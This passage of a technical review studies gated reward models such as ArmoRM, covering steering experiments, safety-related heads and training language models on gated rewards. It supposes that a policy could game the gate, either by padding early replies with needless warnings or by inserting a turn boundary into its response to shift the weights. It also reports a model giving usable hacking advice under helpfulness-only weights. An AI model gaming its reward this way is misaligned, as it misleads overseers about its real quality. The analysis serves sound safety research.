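Wang, Mu and colleagues tested whether changing the weights would change the model's preferences in the expected direction, which a correlation between weights and topics doesn't show. They trained models with ten heads on RPR, in which a stated criterion decides which response is better. For each of 17 criteria, such as scientific rigour, they found the head that the gate associated with it most closely. They then removed the criterion from the prompt and raised that head's weight by hand to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

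The main measure was how often switching on the head corrected a mistake. Among the pairs it got wrong with the head off, the sparse model chose the right response more than 60% of the time when the head had all the weight. Averaged over the four weights, its correction rate was 4.2 points higher than that of the next best model. It also rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

This is better evidence than purity because the researchers changed the weights and observed the result. But the 4.2-point lead is modest, and raising the weight of even a random head in the sparse model changed many preferences. Some of the effect therefore comes from having heads that disagree rather than from choosing the right one.

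A related experiment included ArmoRM. The researchers retrained only the gates, using 50 RPR examples for each of seven criteria, and measured how far accuracy rose:

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 |
| Conventional | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 9.4 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.6 |

ArmoRM gained just 0.63 points, and its accuracy didn't change on five of the seven criteria. The researchers report only accuracy, so it's unclear whether the new examples barely moved the model's weights or moved them without changing the rankings.

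ArmoRM's gate divides its outputs by 10, which dampens the effect of a short training run. ArmoRM's heads may also agree too much for reweighting to help. When the criterion was humour, ArmoRM chose the right response only 14% of the time, presumably because most of its heads scored the more serious one higher. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the gate's priorities on ordinary prompts, but it suggests that relabelling what matters won't easily change which responses ArmoRM scores higher.

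### A head for harmful requests

Wang, Mu and colleagues also trained a sparse model with 20 heads on a general collection of preference pairs that includes risky prompts. Its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 84.8% for the conventional model. A language model described each head based on the 20 prompts where that head had the most weight. The researchers then had another model judge whether test prompts fitted the description, and correlated those judgements with the head's weights. They call this correlation "description fidelity".

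Three of the 20 heads turned out to receive harmful requests. Here they are beside the head for competition maths, with each head's advantage over the average head on the 10% of prompts where it had the most weight:

| Head | Prompts it receives | Description fidelity | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | illegal, harmful or sexually explicit requests | 0.62 | 3.35 |
| 5 | harmful, illegal or policy-violating requests | 0.43 | 7.97 |
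| 18 | illegal, harmful or unethical requests | 0.36 | 6.76 |
| 15 | competition maths | 0.42 | 32.00 |

The gate learned to recognise risky prompts from the prompt alone, although nobody had labelled any as risky, which supports the idea of using a gate. Head 13's fidelity tied for the highest of all 20 heads.

But head 13 also had the smallest advantage of the 20 heads. It was only 3.35 points more accurate than the average head on the prompts the gate sent to it, compared with an average advantage of 15.13 points across the model. One possible reason is that the safety pairs were easy, so every head did well on them. Another is that the head handles harmful requests without having learned much about what makes a response safe. The paper doesn't give the heads' absolute accuracy on these prompts, which would help decide between the two explanations.

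The gate also spreads its weight for risky prompts across several heads. The weights of heads 5 and 18, for example, have a correlation of 0.96. Someone who checked only one safety weight would underestimate how much total weight the gate gives to safety on these prompts.

Sending harmful requests to a particular head doesn't necessarily prioritize safety, because that head could reward the most detailed answer to them. ArmoRM's named heads have an advantage here, because a large weight on the BeaverTails head at least makes the reward depend heavily on a score fitted to safety labels.

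### Reading contributions instead

The same group (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) took up this problem two months later in *Beyond Routing Weights*. They point out that a gate's weights show which prompts a head receives but not how it judges the responses. They instead describe each head using the response pairs on which its contribution is largest, whichever response it favours.

On Reddit data, the weights were a poor guide to what the earlier sparse model did. On the prompts where each head had its highest weights, the head preferred the same response as the whole model only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It agreed with people's choices 52% of the time, and removing it changed the model's choice on about 2% of the pairs. Either these heads scored the responses almost the same, or even their highest weights were modest. In either case, the prompts where a head's weight is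 highest would be a poor place to look for its influence.

They then trained a new model with the same three penalties applied to contributions instead of weights, and compared ways of choosing examples from it. The head agreed with the model's decision on 78% of its examples when they were chosen by weight and 93% when they were chosen by contribution. The head's own accuracy on the chosen pairs also rose, from 64% to 79%.

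However, removing the head changed about 8% of decisions with either method. A head's contribution shows which response it supports and how strongly, but removing even a large contribution reverses a decision only if that contribution exceeds the total margin. If all 20 heads prefer the same response, removing the largest contribution does not change the decision.

Descriptions based on contributions also give a less reassuring picture of safety. *Beyond Routing Weights* lists all 20 heads of a model trained on the same general collection that produced the three heads for harmful requests. None of the descriptions mentions safety or harm. One head favours detailed, structured explanations over refusals or deflections, a preference that is useful on harmless prompts but dangerous when the prompt is harmful. Three others have identical descriptions about following format instructions exactly.

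The model may still take safety into account. A language model wrote each description from just ten pairs and had to name a single pattern, so it could easily miss a preference that many heads share. The two papers also describe different trained models, so the head that favours detail over refusals isn't one of the three that received harmful requests. Still, the same kind of model can appear to have safety specialists when researchers look at its weights but not when they look at its contributions.

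### When odd weights still rank well

A defender of ArmoRM could reply that strange weights do no harm if the heads overlap. Suppose that each head's lead for the better response is a shared quality difference $q$ plus an error of its own, $e_i$. Since the weights sum to 1, the difference in reward is

$$\sum_i w_i (q + e_i) = q + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

If $q$ is 0.10 and the errors are at most 0.02 in size, the difference is between 0.08 and 0.12 for any choice of weights. The better response therefore scores higher even if the model puts all the weight on code complexity for a question about synonyms.

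When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained their model without any penalties, the 20 heads became almost identical. On the pairs where a head contributed most, it agreed with the whole model 99.8% of the time, and removing it changed 0.02% of decisions. Preference accuracy was 70.9%, about the same as with the penalties. In such a model, the weights would have little effect on decisions, whether or not they looked sensible.

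ArmoRM's heads overlap too, but not completely. Replacing fixed weights with the gate raised accuracy on Chat Hard by 14.5 points, which could not have happened if the heads had all ranked the responses the same way. Overlap can therefore make odd weights harmless only on prompts where the gate doesn't change the ranking, because wherever the gate improves the ranking, the heads disagree and it matters which one gets the weight.

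A small weight on the safety head would do little damage if the other heads already score safe responses higher. They may well do so in ordinary cases, since ArmoRM's backbone was trained on general preference data, and even fixed weights reached 90.2 on the benchmark's Safety category. The important exceptions are harmful answers that are accurate, complete and well written, which most of the quality heads would score highly.

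### Tests of the priorities

The most direct test of whether ArmoRM's gate responds to risk would use pairs of prompts that differ only in what makes one of them harmful, such as "How do I get into my car without the key?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's car without the key?" A gate with the intended priorities would give safety more weight on the second prompt, while one that had only learned to identify prompts from the safety datasets would treat both alike because they have the same style.

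The next step is to find out whether the extra weight changes anything. A researcher could score the responses to the risky prompt twice, once with its own weights and once with those of its harmless twin. Suppose that a refusal leads by 0.6 on safety and trails by 0.5 on helpfulness, and that these are the only two attributes:

| Weights from | Safety weight | Helpfulness weight | Refusal's total lead |
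|---|---|---|---|
| The risky prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| The harmless twin | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.17 |

Here the change in weights decides the outcome. If the refusal won with both sets of weights, the attribute scores would explain its win, and the gate would be unnecessary for that pair. Swapping the weights while keeping the scores fixed separates the gate's effect from that of the heads.

Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, would test for the opposite error, in which the gate reacts to alarming words by giving safety too much weight. The extra weight makes little difference if a good answer and a refusal both have high safety scores, but it can favor the refusal if the safety head gives the good answer a lower score.

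ArmoRM makes 60 errors on RewardBench's harmless prompts of this kind and its Do-Not-Answer questions, so the benchmark already contains suitable material. Splitting each error into the contributions of individual attributes would show whether the safety score was wrong, or was right but got too little weight. Developers would need to fix the head that produces the score in the first case, and the gate that sets the weights in the second.

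The remaining test is to remove the safety score. For each pair of responses, a researcher would subtract safety's contribution from the difference in reward and check whether the other response now wins. In the first example of this section, the refusal leads by 0.025 and safety contributes 0.120, so removing safety would reverse the ranking. If ArmoRM prioritises safety appropriately, reversals should be common on risky prompts and rare on maths problems. Frequent reversals on maths problems would suggest that noise in the safety score is deciding comparisons.

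*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a reward model called SARM, which breaks the backbone's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When the researchers altered a safety-related feature, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of other responses stayed largely the same. SARM weights its features the same way for every prompt, so the selectivity came from the feature itself, which is active only in relevant text. An equally selective result for ArmoRM would therefore not show that its gate was responsible, unless swapping the weights between matched prompts also changed the rankings.

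The choice of response pairs matters as much as the choice of prompts. If the rejected response is poorly written as well as harmful, the quality heads will score it lower anyway, and removing the safety score will not change the ranking. Researchers would need pairs in which the harmful response is otherwise excellent, because a gate that prioritizes safety and one that merely rewards good writing would rank the responses differently only in those pairs.

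## Training a language model on a gated reward

When a reward model only has to rank responses, only the order of its scores matters. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward matters too, because larger differences in reward change the language model more. A gate makes the size of the reward depend on the prompt.

Within a single exchange, the language model usually can't change the weights, because they depend only on the prompt. However, ArmoRM finds the end of the prompt by searching the whole text, including the response, for the last place where one turn closes and a reply begins. If the response contained such a place, the gate would take its input from there instead of from the end of the prompt. Generation normally stops when the model ends its turn, so this should happen only if the training code lets generation continue past that point.

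### How the weights change the size of the reward

Developers usually charge the language model for moving away from its starting point. Dorka uses the standard objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, often called the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty for that change. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to write gibberish that scores well.

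Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from a known result about the policy that maximises this objective. For two responses to the same prompt, it implies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))/\kappa}$$

Take two prompts, one risky and one ordinary. On each, the starting model writes a better response half the time and a worse one the other half. The better response leads by 0.4 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness in both cases, and $\kappa$ is 0.1. Only the weights differ:

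| Prompt | Safety weight | Helpfulness weight | Difference in reward | Better response after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 96% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 79% |

The policy moves about three times as far on the risky prompt, measured by KL divergence. Under fixed weighting, the same leads would produce the same shift on both prompts. Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.042 would raise the ordinary prompt to 96%, but it would also raise the risky one to 99.9%, where the policy writes almost nothing else.

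The uneven push may be partly justified. ArmoRM's gate learned its weights with a Bradley-Terry loss that multiplies reward differences by about 100, so a large difference means that people's choice is easy to predict. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, training would multiply the odds of the better response by the predicted odds that people prefer it. But this justifies the uneven push only where the gate's predictions are well calibrated. On prompts unlike its training data, a large difference may just mean that the gate gives a large weight to a head with widely spread scores.

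Some training methods remove most of the effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If it samples two better and two worse responses in the example above, the better ones get +1 and the worse ones −1 on both prompts. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt but doesn't rescale the result. Its values are ±0.21 on the risky prompt and ±0.09 on the ordinary one, so the difference in scale remains.

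GRPO preserves the gate's influence on the order of the responses and on the relative gaps between them. The cancellation is slightly incomplete in practice, because implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A drawback is that if four responses differ by only 0.001 because of noise in the heads, GRPO scales that noise up to the same size as a real difference of 0.31.

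### Conversations the model helps to write

In a longer conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the prompt for the next one, so the model can influence the weights. Suppose nearly any polite reply scores 0.9 on safety and 0.6 on helpfulness. It earns 0.66 when the weights are 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness, but 0.78 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. A model rewarded for every turn could therefore gain 0.12 on its second reply by filling its first with unnecessary warnings, if these caused the gate to switch to the second set of weights, as it would for a risky conversation. To gain as much under the original weights by being more helpful, the model would have to raise its helpfulness score by 0.15.

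GRPO doesn't prevent this if it compares whole conversations, because conversations with the same opening can have different weights by the second turn. A safer method is to compare several replies to exactly the same history and give earlier replies no credit for later rewards. Developers could also compute the weights from the user's messages alone, but the gate would then lack context that is sometimes necessary, such as what "do that again" refers to.

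Whether a language model would learn this trick is an open question. Dorka's experiment used prompts from HH-RLHF, where the earlier turns are already written, and Meng and colleagues sampled replies to existing prompts, so neither policy could influence the conversation history.

### A policy trained to avoid bad outcomes

Dorka's experiment tested whether QRM's predicted distributions are useful in reinforcement learning. Dorka fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then trained two policies from it with RLOO, using two responses per prompt. The first policy's reward was the mean of QRM's distribution. The second's was a risk-averse utility:

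$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

Dorka approximates the expected utility by applying the utility function to each predicted quantile $r$ and averaging the results. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on low rewards. A response that reliably scores 0.5 has the same mean reward as one that is equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.9, but when $\lambda$ is 5, their expected utilities are −0.08 and −0.31. The uncertain response has the same expected utility as one that reliably scores 0.24.

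The risk-averse policy had higher values at the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25, and its expected reward was similar to the other policy's. Dorka concludes that it produces fewer very poor responses. However, QRM both supplied the training reward and scored the final responses, so the experiment shows only that the policy learned to write responses for which QRM predicts a better lower tail. The policy might have done this by becoming blander, if QRM predicts narrower distributions for conventional answers. Human ratings of each policy's worst responses would be much better evidence.

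With the risk-averse utility, unlike the mean, the overall level of reward on a prompt affects how much the policy learns from it. RLOO normally cancels this level, but the utility is curved, so the level changes the size of the differences between responses. With $\lambda$ at 5, a rise in reward from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the utility about twelve times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The policy therefore learns much less from a prompt if the gate puts its weight on heads that score nearly every response highly. This is a problem because Bradley-Terry training leaves the level for each prompt undetermined.

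### ArmoRM as a source of preference labels

ArmoRM's best-documented use in training is labeling preference pairs for SimPO, a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. SimPO trains a language model directly on the pairs, raising the average log-probability per token of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a target margin between them. Before training, Meng and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled five responses to each from the model they were about to train, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Training uses only these pairs, not the scores, so the gate can affect it only by changing which response ranks first or last.

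They first used a reward model called PairRM, then switched to ArmoRM. Here are the results for Llama-3 8B Instruct:

| Test | Before training | SimPO, PairRM labels | SimPO, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 26.0 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 68.7 | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 66.5 |

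The first two rows are win rates against versions of GPT-4, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Meng and colleagues changed two of SimPO's settings along with the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But they also trained models with eight other algorithms, and all eight scored 1.0 to 11.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 with ArmoRM's labels, so better labels are the most likely explanation for the gains.

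Some of the gain may come from preferences that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo share, since several of ArmoRM's heads were trained on GPT-4's grades and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. Votes by real users suggest that shared preferences don't explain all of it. When Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and it moved from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

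The trained Gemma models also wrote longer answers, despite ArmoRM's verbosity correction. According to princeton-nlp's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, responses on AlpacaEval 2 became 17% longer with SimPO and 28% longer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an older algorithm that measures each response's probability against the starting model's. ArmoRM supplied the labels in both cases, so the algorithm must account for some of the difference. The SimPO model's answers to maths problems became shorter.

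The worst side effect appeared in the Llama-3 model. After its release, users told Meng and colleagues that it had become worse at maths and general knowledge. In tests without worked examples in the prompt, its GSM8K score had fallen from 78.5 to 57.4 and its MMLU score from 61.7 to 54.9. Halving the learning rate almost eliminated the losses (the scores were 77.0 and 62.3) but reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 44.6%. Gemma 2 kept its abilities at every learning rate they tried. ArmoRM's labels are unlikely to be the cause, because the table shows an even larger drop in maths with PairRM's labels.

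None of these comparisons measures the effect of the gate alone. PairRM and ArmoRM are entirely different models, and Dorka's two policies share the same gate. Neither Dorka nor Meng and colleagues trained a policy on fixed weights for comparison. Wang and colleagues did compare gated and fixed variants, but only on a benchmark for reward models. The gated variant led by about four points there, which may or may not carry over to language models trained on its output.

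A developer could start to test the gate's effect without training anything, by scoring the same five responses per prompt with both variants and counting how often the top or bottom response changes. If both variants nearly always gave the same top and bottom responses, training on their labels would produce nearly the same model. If the results often differed, the developer could measure the gate's effect by training one model on each set of labels, with the same settings and several random seeds. Human judges would be preferable to GPT-4 for the reason above.

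### Putting the gate in the language model instead

A gate can also go inside the language model, where it changes how the model writes instead of how a reward model scores the result. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) trains one expert per objective, such as helpfulness or safety. Each expert is a set of small additions to the layers of a shared, frozen language model. At every layer, a gate uses the current hidden state to set how much of each expert's addition to apply. Since the hidden states change as the model writes, the mix can shift partway through a response, which isn't possible with a gate that uses only the prompt.

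Kong and colleagues evolve the gates instead of training them by gradient descent. They start with a population of random gates, combine the parameters of pairs and add random noise. They then score the resulting models with a separate reward for each objective and keep the gates that most extend the range of available trade-offs. A user who wants, say, 70% helpfulness and 30% safety gets whichever surviving gate scores best with those weights.

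To show why the mix should depend on the prompt, they compared two ways of merging helpfulness and safety experts. The fixed method uses the user's weights directly as the mix for every prompt. The other tries many mixes on each prompt and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Fixed mix | Best mix per prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 1.5% |
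| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.668 | 13.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.582 | 0.655 | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.684 | 0.728 | 6.4% |

These gains are upper bounds, because the second method chooses a mix after seeing the rewards, which no gate can do. Picking the highest of many scores also favors samples that scored well by chance. That may explain the 6.4% gain even for a user who cares only about helpfulness, for whom the helpfulness expert alone should be close to ideal. The baseline is also weak, because the best fixed mix for a user may differ from the user's weights.

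The trained gates did better than fixed merging. On the helpfulness and safety task, Evolutionary Soups had the highest average weighted reward, 0.78, of the methods that let users adjust the trade-off. Rewarded Soups, which merges experts with a fixed mix, was the next strongest overall. But Evolutionary Soups also varies the mix between layers. The variant most like ArmoRM's gate, which chose one mix from the prompt and applied it at every layer, was one of the two weakest that Kong and colleagues tested. They didn't test a mix that varied by layer but stayed the same for every prompt, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting to context.

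In a smaller experiment, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, two output heads and a gate that weights them by prompt, then trained it to write positive film and book reviews. Its sentiment scores were 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for an ordinary model trained with DPO. The ordinary model had only one head, so here too we can't tell whether the gain came from the second head, the gate or both.

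A gate in the language model also leaves open how much each objective should count, which ArmoRM's gate is meant to determine. In Evolutionary Soups, the user sets the weights, and they stay the same for every prompt. Asked how to hack a computer network, the model gave usable advice when helpfulness had all the weight. With equal weights, it refused and suggested legitimate security resources, and with all the weight on safety, it only refused. Kong and colleagues warn that anyone who has the experts and the gates can switch to the less safe setting without retraining.
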